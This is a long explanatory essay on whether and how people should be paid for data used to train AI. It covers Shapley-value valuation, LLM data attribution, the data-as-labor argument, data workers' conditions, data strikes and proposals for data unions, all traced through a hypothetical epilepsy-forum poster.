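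The low price carries over better to AI training, because the developer, like the intermediary that strips out names, gains only what Ruth's posts add to a pattern that thousands of other patients' posts also show. Payments hold up when the buyer wants to know about Ruth herself, but that case is the least like training a chatbot.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the analysis around training data. In its model, an AI firm tries to estimate the best answer to a user's question. Each creator's work equals that answer plus two errors. One is the creator's own and shrinks with effort. The other is a fashion or bias that affects everyone's work, though some creators follow it more than others. Creators have full legal rights over their work, but there is only one buyer. This is a monopsony, a market where one buyer, or very few, can hold the price down.

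To get more effort from a creator, the firm must pay a higher rate on all of her effort, so it buys less than would be best for society. A creator who ignores the common fashion makes half the ideal effort, while in a very large crowd of equally conventional creators, each makes about 79% of it. Dai and colleagues call this gap the originality penalty. The term means that the market falls further short of what original creators' work deserves, not that they earn less than imitators. In their account, the buyer's power causes the underpayment, and the similarity of people's work only determines who bears most of it.

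This is close to the opposite of the worry in *Too Much Data*, because here the market produces too little good data. The shortage may also get worse over time. As AI models improve, creators rely on them more, their work becomes more alike, and the next model learns from poorer material. But the creators in this economic model work only for the AI firm's money, which fits commissioned examples much better than Ruth's ten years of posts to fellow patients.

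### Sharing out the value of a pooled dataset

Low prices don't by themselves prove that each person's data contributes little, because that depends on how one measures a contribution. Suppose A and B hold identical copies of some data worth 10 to a developer, and C holds different data worth another 5. Together their data is worth 15. The obvious test, called leave-one-out, is to remove one contributor at a time and see how much value disappears. Removing only A or only B loses no value, because the other still has a copy. Removing C loses 5, so under this test C gets credit for 5 and nobody gets credit for the other 10.

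The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this. Imagine the contributors arriving in a random order, with each credited for whatever she adds on arrival. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n) × sum over S of [V(S with i) − V(S)] ÷ (number of groups the same size as S)

Here n is the number of contributors, S ranges over every group that leaves out contributor i, including the empty group, and V is the value of a model trained on a group's data.

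A adds 10 when joining an empty group or a group with only C, and nothing when B is already there. A's average contribution is 10 to an empty group, 5 to a group of one and 0 to a group of two. The average of those three figures is 5, which is A's value. B's value is also 5, and so is C's, because C always adds 5. The three values add up to 15.

According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), the Shapley value is the only measure that meets a set of fairness conditions. For example, contributors who add nothing to any group get nothing, and two who always add the same amount get the same. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to machine learning, partly to help pay people fairly. They trained a model to predict cancer from the records of 1,000 British patients. Its accuracy fell when they removed patients starting with the highest values,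 and improved when they started with the lowest.

Some contributions made the model worse. In a test on colon cancer with records from 22 health centers, Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value. Older people are generally more likely to get the disease, but in Nottingham's records the patients who developed it were no older than the rest. A payment scheme based on the formula would have to decide how to treat people whose data has a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou also stress that a value holds only for a given training method, test and set of other data, so a patient's record has no price of its own.

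Shapley's formula is a rule for dividing value fairly, but a buyer has no reason to follow it. A developer needs only one copy, so it can bargain with A and B separately and get them to undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If A and B sold together, they could demand up to 10, which is the basic argument for data unions.

Even the fair share becomes small in a crowd. If 1,000 people held the copy instead of two, each would get 0.01. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, found a general version of this. When there are many data owners, one owner's Shapley value is roughly

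(her amount of data ÷ the average amount) × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) ÷ I

where I is the number of owners and c measures how far her data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the model's performance. Going from 1,000 owners to a million makes her value about 520 times smaller. An owner whose data is typical has a c of zero, and her value shrinks even faster. The result assumes that the other owners come from one population and that performance depends on the mix of data instead of the amount. Ruth's posts are unusual compared with the web as a whole, which should help her if the developer wants good answers about epilepsy. They are much less unusual compared with the rest of the forum.

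### Measuring contributions to a large model

Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large language model. The formula requires a separate model trained on each possible group of contributors, and 30 contributors form more than a billion groups. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by adding contributors one at a time in random orders. They stop partway through each order when the gains become very small, and count the remaining contributors' gains in that order as zero.

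Researchers who work on larger models try to estimate a text's effect without retraining. Most use gradients, which record how training on a text would adjust each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. If a training text and a test question would adjust the parameters in the same direction, the text probably helped the model with that question. Gradients are hard to store, however, because each one contains a number for every parameter. Ran, Xie and colleagues calculate that the gradients of just 10,000 texts for a model with 7 billion parameters would take up about 140 terabytes (*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, 2026).

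Ran and colleagues keep a compressed record of the final layer only, where the useful signal is concentrated. This needs up to 112 times less storage than an earlier method and works for models with 32 billion parameters. They tested it by finding planted examples, telling financial texts from medical ones and picking out high-quality data. These tests show that the method can find the kind of text that matters, but not that it can measure how much one writer contributed, which a payment would require.

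Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on a larger model, with 110 billion parameters. Checking the methods' accuracy required retraining, which they did only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and compared the actual changes with the estimates. On the smallest model, the best method's ranking of the passages had a correlation of 0.845 with the true ranking.

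That is a good score, but the test was very small. The 512 passages total about 65,000 tokens, which is a sixth of what Ruth has written and roughly a three-millionth of the smallest typical training set. Even at that scale, Liu and colleagues had to use more precise arithmetic and turn off a source of randomness in training to detect the effect of removing one passage.

Paying by measured contribution would also invite cheating. *ANML* (2026) points out that Shapley methods ignore where data came from, so a deliberately planted harmful example earns credit if it reduces the model's training error. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still list measuring data's value and its contribution to production among the field's open problems.

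*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes treating a whole group of data as a single contributor, which makes the calculation more manageable. Estimating the value of a few hundred large sources is more realistic than doing so for millions of people, and developers also find large sources easiest to license. With this method, the forum could learn roughly what its archive is worth to a model, but not how much of that value is due to Ruth.

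## What follows if producing data counts as work?

Supporters of the labor framing think Ruth could be paid before anyone can measure what her posts add to a model. Hospitals pay nurses without knowing what each one adds to revenue, and wages depend on bargaining, custom and law as well as output. In their view, companies now profit from ten years of Ruth's writing without having bargained with her over it.

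### From free services to data work

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, Jaron Lanier proposed that computers keep track of who contributed what data and pay those people small sums when a service used it. Internet users mostly pay nothing for online services and receive no money for the data they supply. Lanier saw this as a poor form of barter because it gives people no reason to supply better data. For example, someone who corrects fifty of a translation program's mistakes gets the same free program as someone who corrects none.

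Five economists and computer scientists, including Lanier and Weyl, put this complaint into economic terms in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They argued that companies treat data as capital. On this view, data is a by-product of consumption and belongs to whoever collects it. If data were treated as labor, it would be the users' own product and most of the benefit would go to them. They conceded that the contrast is too sharp, since companies also have to track, record and organize what users do.

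In the same year Posner and Weyl gave the idea a chapter in *Radical Markets*, a book of proposals for new kinds of markets. Both works start their argument with monopsony, since a few platforms collect data from a very large number of people, none of whom matters much individually. An ordinary monopsonist pushes wages down, but a platform can pay no wage at all, because most users don't know that their data is worth anything and never ask for one. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues trace the habit of giving data away to the early internet, when companies sought users first and looked for a business model later. The companies settled on targeted advertising, and people were still handing over data for free when it became valuable for AI.

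Posner and Weyl add that the wage is not exactly zero, since users enjoy the services. In a public radio segment carried by WVPE, a reporter estimated that the free help he had received, including repair advice, a restaurant guide and a map, was worth about $130.

Free data is often poor data. A company that doesn't pay the people who produce its data cannot reward those who know most, so it hires strangers with little context to label their work, or requires feedback from users before letting them in, as with the puzzles in which website visitors identify traffic lights. Data about how people do their jobs is even scarcer, because workers expect pay and their employers won't give internal records away. Dai and colleagues' model of commissioned work later predicted the same shortage.

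If AI takes over more jobs, more of the economy's income will go to the AI's owners. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues observed that Facebook, Google and Microsoft each matched or exceeded a company like Walmart in market value while employing a tenth or a hundredth as many people. One response is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They preferred instead to pay people for the data that trains AI, which would create new "data jobs" and preserve the self-respect that many people get from working.

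All this depends on data staying valuable as more of it accumulates. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that extra data soon adds little when a program estimates one fixed quantity. But with more data, machine learning moves on to harder tasks, which may be worth more. *Radical Markets* uses speech recognition as its example. A program that gets nine words in ten right is nearly useless because correcting its errors takes so long, so the last few points of accuracy are worth more than all the earlier ones.

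This argument is good for data as a whole but weaker for the value of each piece. If going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes ten times as much data as reaching 90%, each recording becomes more valuable only if that step is worth more than ten times as much as the first. Even then, one speaker among millions could refuse to be recorded without the company noticing.

### A family's income from data

*Radical Markets* includes a rough estimate of the money at stake. The estimate assumes that within twenty years AI that uses unpaid data will make up 10% of the economy, that labor's fair share of that sector is two-thirds, as elsewhere, and that fair pay would expand the sector's output by 30%. The economy would then grow by 3%, and about 9% of it would move from owners of capital to workers. In 2018 the American economy produced about $20 trillion and the country had 327 million people, so 9% came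 to roughly $5,500 per person, or $22,000 for a family of four.

The arithmetic needs a correction. In an economy of 100, the sector grows from 10 to 13, and workers get two-thirds of that, or 8.7. Owners of capital keep 4.3, down from 10, so 5.7 of the workers' gain comes from them and the other 3 from new output. Without that growth, workers would get two-thirds of 10, or 6.7, and a family's share would fall to about $16,000.

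The growth figure looks optimistic. It rests on an analogy with the early twentieth century, when fairer treatment of workers accompanied faster productivity growth. Posner and Weyl admit that much else was happening then and that cause and effect are hard to separate. Their allies Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite evidence for monopsony that also makes rapid growth less likely. In an experiment that varied pay at random on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the amount of work people offered changed proportionally much less than the pay did. The response was weaker still in a Microsoft program that rewards people for using its search engine.

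Economists call this ratio the elasticity of supply. When it is low, a buyer can cut pay and lose few workers, which is the point Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues wanted to make. But raising pay then brings in little extra work. If the elasticity is 0.1 and each piece of data is worth a dollar to the buyer, the buyer earns most by paying about nine cents. Paying the full dollar, eleven times as much, would bring in only about 27% more data, and output would rise by less than that because data is one input among several. Contributors would be much better off, but AI would not improve nearly as much. This calculation leaves out any improvement in data quality that better pay might bring.

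The two-thirds share is the weakest assumption. In the rest of the economy it covers everyone's wages, so an AI company could give all of it to the people who supply data only if it paid its engineers nothing. Two-thirds is also high for today's economy, since workers' share of American income has fallen to its lowest level on record (Fortune, 2026). Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues roughly estimated that the share at the big technology companies was already far below average in 2018. They saw this as a sign that someone was going unpaid. It could equally mean that computers and software do more of the work in that sector, in which case fair pay for data would not bring the share back to two-thirds.

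If data suppliers received a tenth of the sector's income and output did not grow, a family of four would get about $2,400 a year. Even that figure might be too high. The calculation divides the money among Americans only, although the data comes from all over the world, and Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that companies would recover much of the cost by raising prices. The money is also unlikely to be split equally, because a market would pay a specialist far more for data than someone who posts holiday pictures.

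The economist David Levine (2020) reviewed the whole book for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl* and judged most of its proposals "not sufficiently well thought out to constitute a serious plan of action." The data chapter's estimate shows how much could be at stake if AI became a large part of the economy and its data suppliers had the standing of employees, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could expect to earn.

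### "Data dignity" and the dignity framing

Lanier and Weyl often call their program "data dignity", a name that can cause confusion. Lanier and Balwit (2020), in *Data Dignity*, define the basic idea as paying people more often for the value they create online. RadicalxChange, the foundation that Weyl started to promote ideas from *Radical Markets*, puts more weight on joint control. In its view, people bargain with technology companies as if each had a separate dataset, although sharing data also affects their friends and family. RadicalxChange's *Data Dignity* therefore calls for collective bargaining over both how companies use data and what they pay.

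In this program, dignity means that workers are recognized and paid for what they contribute. Under the dignity framing, some control over personal data can't be sold at any price. Suppose the epilepsy forum's members voted to license their archive for a generous fee. A supporter of data dignity would probably count that as a success. Under the dignity framing, it would still matter whether Ruth's brother had agreed and whether Ruth could change her mind after taking the money.

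Both sides object to companies taking data without asking, and a collective that can negotiate a price can also refuse to sell. They disagree about whether a fair enough deal would remove the objection.

### Does posting on a forum count as work?

Many people understandably find it odd to call a forum post labor. Work in the everyday sense takes priority over other things and deserves pay or at least thanks, because it takes effort and other people need it done. Suppose Ruth is writing a post when her brother calls her to dinner. If she says she can't come because she is working, he has grounds to complain. If the forum employed her to answer newcomers' questions, her excuse would make sense, even if she were writing the same post. A professor who looks up an article online is working for the university, but few people would say she is also working for the search engine.

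This test counts against most data from everyday life, though it isn't decisive. For a long time people didn't regard housework or caring for relatives as real work either, and Posner and Weyl compare unpaid data production with such work. Ruth's long posts about managing seizures took effort and helped others, so they come closer to ordinary work than a log of the pages she visited.

Another approach is to ask why the law treats labor differently from other things people sell. Most people need a regular income and can get it only by selling their labor. An employer can usually replace one worker more easily than the worker can find another job. Employment contracts also leave much unspecified, which gives the employer room to abuse its authority. Minimum wages, safety rules and the right to strike exist largely to correct this imbalance.

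People who supply data are in a similar position. Almost everyone online supplies some, so a platform is barely affected when one person leaves, but that person may lose touch with friends or give up years of saved material. The terms of service let the platform reuse the data for purposes not mentioned at the start, which is how Ruth's posts became training data. On this argument, the law should help people bargain over data together, whether or not producing it feels like work.

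The comparison has two weaknesses. Ruth doesn't earn her living from her posts, so a minimum wage, which protects people who depend on their wages, makes less sense for her than the right to organize. Customers of banks and insurers also face take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and nobody concludes that they are workers. Weak bargaining power is a good reason for some kind of collective protection, but it doesn't show that labor law is the best model.

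Supporters of the labor framing also disagree about why people who produce data have little bargaining power. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues stress the size of the buyers and list competition first among the possible remedies, since Apple or Amazon might gain by treating users better than Facebook and Google do. If the cause is that each person is dispensable, competition will help much less, because a small chatbot company can do without Ruth's conversations as easily as a large one. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of competing platforms, in which rivalry did not reliably raise data prices, is consistent with this.

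*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation." This broad definition covers paid jobs such as labeling images, but also posting, searching and carrying a phone that reports its location. The paper therefore sorts data labor along six dimensions, and the most important one here is whether people know that someone is capturing what they do. People know this when they rate a restaurant online, but often don't when a search engine records their clicks, and those who solve an image puzzle to enter a website may not realize that they are labeling pictures.

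People who don't know their data is being recorded can't refuse, strike or ask for a wage. The first task is therefore to make the recording visible, and Li and colleagues point to a tool that shows Facebook users in real time what their attention is worth. It also matters whether people know what the data is for. Ruth has always known that the forum stores her posts, but when she started writing she had no reason to think of AI training. Knowledge alone doesn't give people power, though. Crowd workers sometimes knowingly complete tasks that invade their privacy because they need the money.

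### People who already earn wages

People who make training data to order meet every test of work, since they know what they are producing, do it for a living, and have agreed to a rate. Yet many of them do not earn a secure living. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reported by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care.

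Two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with median pay and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Experts with rare skills earn much more, but the surveyed workers lacked the usual protections of employment. Treating data production as work would help them most if it turned casual tasks into jobs with those protections.

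Employees whose methods end up in AI systems are a third group, and perhaps the hardest case. The know-how of an experienced buyer or dispatcher used to exist mainly in that person's head, so the employer could pay for its use but couldn't keep it when the person left. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains that software can now record this previously tacit local knowledge and can process far more information than a manager could. Both changes make it easier to move decisions from the people on the spot to the center, which removes one of the main reasons for giving those people authority.

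The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organization, warns that the same knowledge is also passing from employers to their software suppliers. An AI tool can record the order in which its users do things and the judgments they make. According to the institute's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), the standard terms of many software contracts don't stop the supplier from training its next model on these records, and most British firms don't know this. A multinational consumer goods company told the institute that handing over such data posed an "existential threat" to its business.

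Large chatbot developers generally don't train on business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees, so the warning applies more to other software with AI features, and to firms that accept contracts without reading them. Data protection law may not help, since a method of scheduling deliveries contains little information about any identifiable person. Treating data as property doesn't obviously help the employee either, because the employer usually owns what its staff produce.

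| Who produces the data | Knowledge of the recording | Pay | What treating it as work could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of forums and chatbots | They know they are writing, but often not that it trains AI | Free services | A claim to payment, and firmer legal ground for bargaining together |
| People who make data to order | Full | A rate per task or hour | Pay for waiting, a minimum wage, benefits |
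| Employees who use AI tools | Often little | A salary, with nothing extra for the record | A say over the recording and its later use |

Treating data as labor helps employees mainly because their employer then has to negotiate over recording them. Meta's staff had no contract term to rely on when they petitioned against keystroke logging. Hollywood actors were better placed because they already had a union. Ajunwa describes how the union's demands in the 2023 strike included limits on using AI to capture actors' past and current performances. A salary pays for this year's work, but it isn't obvious that it also pays for training a system that could do the job for every employer at once.

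### What the training data would cost at a wage

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers would produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour. On these assumptions, the text would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model.

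At the method's rate of 30 words a minute, an hour's work produces 1,800 words, so a thousand words cost $2.14. At that price, the typical training sets described earlier, of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, would cost from about $320 million to $32 billion. Ruth's 300,000 words would take 167 hours and cost $642. These figures are low for the work involved, because the wage is about half the American federal minimum of $7.25 and the rate leaves out time spent on research, revision or ten years of living with epilepsy.

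The result shows that web text is not a free natural resource. People put an enormous amount of work into it, and developers were spared nearly all of the expense. But the result is a replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to produce the text again, and a market price can be far lower.

The main reason is that the text already exists. Ruth wrote her posts for other patients and would have done so without payment. She has no expenses left to recover, so the least she would accept depends on how she feels about the developer using the posts and on what that use reveals about her. The most the developer would offer is what the posts add to its model, which is close to nothing. Neither figure is related to the $642. And because data is nonrival, she doesn't have to do the work again for the next buyer.

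Replacement cost matters when a developer needs data that nobody has written yet, because it then has to pay someone enough to do the work. This happens in post-training, the later stage of development in which a model learns from examples and feedback that people prepare. The newsletter essay *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that good human data for this stage costs more than the computing power the stage uses. It quotes a report that Scale AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

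A law that made developers pay wages for existing text would therefore not produce the billions that Kandpal and Raffel estimate. Paying Ruth the federal minimum wage for her 167 hours would cost $1,208, and a developer that could manage without her posts would drop them. A minimum wage would work much like a ban on training with ordinary web text. Developers would use less of it and turn to out-of-copyright books or text written by other AI models.

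AI developers can do without any one writer's text but not everyone's, so a group that could withhold a whole body of text could bargain over payment for it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes the labor argument on this basis. It calls for people who produce information to negotiate together, and for researchers to find better ways to measure what data adds to a model, so that both sides have a basis for agreeing on a price.

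## Can data unions win better terms than individuals?

A data union is an organization that bargains over data on behalf of many people, such as the members of Ruth's epilepsy forum. Its bargaining power depends on how much of the data it controls, whether the developer already has a copy, and whether the law makes the developer negotiate.

### What a data union would do

Suppose 20,000 of the forum's members form a union. Each authorizes it to exercise her copyright in her posts and any rights she has to refuse their use. The members then vote on terms. They might allow training for a tool that predicts seizures, forbid any transfer to insurers, and ask for a fee. A developer that wants the archive has to accept the terms or go without. If the developer signs, the union checks that it keeps its promises and decides what to do with the money.

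In *Data Unions*, Freedman (2023) imagines an elected body that receives people's data before any platform does, so companies have to go to the union for access. Most versions of the idea would pay the members, but Freedman's union would charge companies fees and spend them on its own work. Freedman argues that tiny individual payments would be too complicated and would encourage people to share more personal data. Such a union could pass the acquisition test without increasing Ruth's income.

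A cooperative is a business that its members own. If Ruth and the other patients bought the forum and ran it together, they would no longer need to bargain with its owners but would still have to bargain with AI developers. A few data cooperatives already exist, including in Switzerland. Garden (2024) points out in *Platform Unions* that worker-owned cooperatives have been hard to expand, whereas a union can negotiate with a company of any size.

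In a data trust, trustees control the data and must act in the interests of the people it comes from. Those people need not elect the trustees or vote on anything. Houser and Bagby (2023), in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems*, favor trusts because they doubt that antitrust suits and stricter privacy laws can deal with both too much data sharing and too little. A data union could also put its members' data in a trust.

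### What scattered users overlook

Weak bargaining power is one reason for users to organize. Another, according to the economists Lin William Cong and Simon Mayer, is that users acting individually share the wrong amount of data even when companies pay them for it. The current version of their model is in *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy* (2023).

Two companies compete over two periods. In the first, each company decides how much to invest in collecting data, what to charge for its service and what to pay users for their data. Users choose a company and decide how much data to share, weighing the payment against the loss of privacy. In the second period, the companies use the data to improve their services and set new prices, and users may switch. More data improves a service, which attracts more users and supports a higher price. Companies therefore charge little in the first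 period and make their money in the second.

Each user is too small to affect any of this, so she overlooks three consequences of her choice:

- Her data improves the service for other users.
- It can help one company pull so far ahead that competition weakens and prices rise.
- Her willingness to share affects whether companies find it worth investing in data at all.

In a hypothetical service with a million users, sharing data costs each user $2 in lost privacy. Each person's data improves the service by a thousandth of a cent for every user, or $10 in total. But each user gets only a thousandth of a cent from sharing their own data, so they all keep it private and each miss the $8 net gain they would get if everyone shared.

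Now suppose each person's data also strengthens the company enough to add two thousandths of a cent to everyone's bill, or $20 in total. The company offers each person $3. Everyone accepts, because $3 is more than $2, and ends up $9 worse off (3 + 10 − 2 − 20).

Whether companies are more likely to collect too little data or too much depends on how evenly matched they are. In the paper's first version, *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, Cong and Mayer found that similar companies compete hard on price and collect too little data. If one company is much better at using data, users may give it too much and be harmed by its dominance later.

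They then tested the usual remedies. Privacy laws such as the GDPR change little in the model because companies pass the cost on in higher prices. Forcing companies to share data with rivals weakens the dominant one, but each company then waits for the other to collect data, so there can be less of it overall. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Data Neutrality, Data Supply, and Market Competition*, found that equal-access rules can also reduce the supply of data, and that this loss can outweigh the gain in competition.

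In Cong and Mayer's model, a market for data does not solve the problem either. If users own their data, they sell it to every company, including ones they don't use. No company then gains an advantage by investing in data collection, so companies collect too little. If companies own the data, the stronger one buys the weaker one's, which reduces competition further. Jones and Tonetti counted wide licensing by users as the main benefit of consumer ownership, but in their model data is a free by-product of every sale, so it needs no such investment.

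A union can correct both mistakes because it counts the effects on all users. It can top up what members earn from sharing data when they share too little, or tax their sharing when they share too much. A trust could do the same by collecting the data itself and setting the price each company pays.

Cong and Mayer's first version reports that the union always makes users better off. This result depends heavily on their definition of the union, which represents all users and aims only to maximize their combined welfare. A real union has to recruit its members and settle their disagreements. The model also fits Ruth's chatbot conversations better than her forum posts, because she benefits when her conversations improve a chatbot she uses but may never use the system that learns from her posts.

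### How many people would have to strike?

A union's main threat is to withhold data. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated this with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Their smaller dataset has a million ratings from 6,040 people. In a strike, people delete their ratings but keep using the service, which can then recommend them only films with high average scores. In a boycott, they also stop using the service.

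The researchers treated a film as a person's favorite if that person had rated it four stars or more. They had the system recommend as many films to each person as that person had favorites, then checked how many of the recommendations were favorites. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the favorites. When 30% of users went on strike, it found 76.7%. When 30% joined a boycott, it found 53.9%, mainly because the researchers counted no successes for people who had left.

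The strike wiped out half the gain from personalization, but it looks almost harmless because that gain is only 1.4 percentage points in this dataset. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) described the result as a 50% cut in accuracy, which greatly overstates it. Losing half the gain can still be expensive, since Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalized recommendations are worth $1 billion to Netflix.

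The effect was weaker in a dataset twenty times larger:

| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalization lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalization lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With 20 million ratings, everyone else's data reflected most of the strikers' tastes. A strike would have needed 77% of users to hurt the remaining users as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset. Most of the 37% loss came from strikers no longer getting personal recommendations.

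This limits what a strike against a chatbot can achieve. If Ruth opts out of training, the chatbot still answers her as well as before, so the company loses only the improvement her data would have made to other people's answers. That loss shrinks as datasets grow, and a language model's training data is far larger than a set of 20 million ratings.

A strike by similar people can do more damage in a narrow area. When half of the horror fans went on strike, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the other horror fans as for everyone else. For users under 18, the ratio was nine. The changes were small (0.27% against 0.03% for the under-18s), and a strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for other artists. Still, the pattern suggests that the epilepsy forum could affect a model's answers about epilepsy, even if it couldn't affect the model in general.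 The people who got worse answers would mostly be other patients, whom the members joined the forum to help.

Vincent and colleagues treated 30% as a realistic turnout for a data strike because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. That estimate is generous, since a strike needs people to act against the same company at the same time.

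Vincent and Hecht's follow-up, *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"* (2021), studies users who give their data to a competitor. Redundant data protects a large company from a strike, but it should make this tactic stronger, because the same data is worth far more to a rival that has little.

### Old copies and synthetic text

The simulations assume that strikers can erase their past ratings and that the company then rebuilds its system without them. AI developers are in a much stronger position. Ruth's old posts may be in Common Crawl's archive, in several companies' storage and in models already trained, so a strike by the forum would mainly withhold what its members write from now on.

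Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text that AI models write to train other models. In 2024 Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on text that other models had written or rewritten. Vincent, Prewitt and Li note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI laboratories also try to train on the output of their competitors' leading models. A developer that failed to reach a deal with the forum might therefore get much of the forum's knowledge from a model already trained on the archive.

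Synthetic text can replace general writing and well-known facts much better than it can replace information nobody has recorded yet. A model can generate many believable accounts of a new epilepsy drug's side effects, but those accounts aren't evidence of which side effects patients actually have. A union is therefore strongest when it controls access to new information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li suggest starting unions and other trusted intermediaries around data that few companies have collected so far, such as recordings from brain implants and detailed health tracking.

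### Proposals that would make companies negotiate

Vincent, Prewitt and Li focus mainly on people who produce information for a living, such as journalists, researchers and artists. Information costs almost nothing to copy, and competition pushes its price towards zero, so they want producers in each field to form joint ventures that pool their rights and stop companies from training without permission. Information now tends to be either secret or open to everyone. The joint ventures would add a middle option, in which representatives release it on agreed terms. Companies would still be free to walk away, so the plan relies on producers withholding their information.

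In an August 2026 policy brief, *Toward Associational Data Rights*, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, including Viljoen, propose giving the organizations legal power instead, through a new kind of nonprofit called a Data Rights Association. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission would certify each one. An association could demand negotiations with a company if 25,000 of its members used the company's product, if its members brought the company an estimated $1 million a year, or if it showed that the product was doing serious and lasting harm to communities it represents. Smaller associations could combine to reach the threshold, as the forum's union of 20,000 would have to.

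The company would then have a duty to bargain in good faith. It would have to meet the association, supply relevant information and get the association's consent before changing its data terms. If the two sides could not agree, each would submit a final offer, and a neutral panel would choose the one closer to what it considers fair. This rewards moderate offers. Suppose the panel thinks $6 per member is fair, the company offers $1 and the association asks for $20. The panel would pick $1. If the association had asked for $10, it would have won.

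The threshold of 25,000 people is far lower than the number a strike would need. For a chatbot with 100 million users, it is 0.025% of users, while a 30% strike would need 30 million people. The association's power would come almost entirely from the panel. The award could be substantial if the panel priced the members' data as a pool, but close to zero if it priced each member's data separately.

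Members could sue an association that was careless, hid important information or put its own interests first. They could leave for a competing association or belong to several, though usually only one association's terms would apply to each product. An association could fund itself through membership fees, charges to companies set by law, or a percentage of the payments due to members.

Garden, a labor law professor, starts with social media, where users care about how a platform moderates posts as well as how it uses data. An American workplace has no union unless a majority votes for one. Garden would instead give platform users a union by default and let them choose only which one, because users without a union accept the platform's rules rather than negotiate individually. She is less certain whether one union should represent everybody. A single union prevents the platform from playing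 several off against each other, but it makes each election all-or-nothing, and in workplaces employers fight hard to win such elections.

| Proposal | Who bargains | Why the company negotiates | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman | Elected unions, organized by place or by policy | The union holds the data | The union's own work |
| Vincent, Prewitt and Li | Joint ventures of information producers | The producers can withhold their work | The producers |
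| Cochrane and colleagues | Certified nonprofit associations | A legal duty, backed by arbitration | Members, perhaps less a share for the association |
| Garden | Elected platform unions | A continuing legal duty | Her focus is platform rules, with pay secondary |

No legislature has adopted any of these plans. Garden accepts that her plan is not politically feasible today, and she expects free-speech objections under the First Amendment to have a good chance of succeeding in the current Supreme Court.

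### Europe's rules for intermediaries

The European Union regulates data intermediaries, which connect the people data comes from with its buyers. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires many of them to register with a national authority and stay neutral. Intermediaries may not use the data they handle for their own purposes, and those that serve individuals must act in those people's best interests. The act explicitly covers data cooperatives that negotiate terms for their members.

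The act has produced a public register of approved intermediaries, but it gives them little bargaining power because no company has to deal with them. It aims to make people and firms confident enough to share more data. *Private sector trust in data sharing enablers in the European Union*, from the European Commission's research center, likewise treats low trust among firms as the main obstacle to sharing, and recommends balancing voluntary sharing with some compulsion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary, which suggests the rules had attracted less business than it had hoped.

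European law also limits what a union could promise a buyer. People cannot waive their rights under the GDPR, so Ruth could join a cooperative, let it license her chats on the basis of her consent, and withdraw that consent a month later. This protects her from her own union as well as from the developer, but a buyer will pay less for data it might have to stop using.

The European Commission's "Data Union Strategy" refers to a single European market for data, not to unions of this kind. RadicalxChange still used the consultation to press its case. In its submission, *EU Data Union Strategy*, Henderson and Lakoubay (2025) argued that AI makes information so easy to extract and copy that the people who produce it can no longer earn a return.

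### Competition law

Sellers who agree on a price normally form an illegal cartel. American law makes exceptions for labor unions and, since the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, for farmers who sell through cooperatives. Patients who post on a forum fit neither exception, and freelance journalists may not count as employees, which the union exception generally requires. Vincent, Prewitt and Li think fear of prosecution may be the most basic obstacle to organizing, and they ask competition authorities to declare data joint ventures lawful. They add that American states might be able to shield such groups from federal antitrust law.

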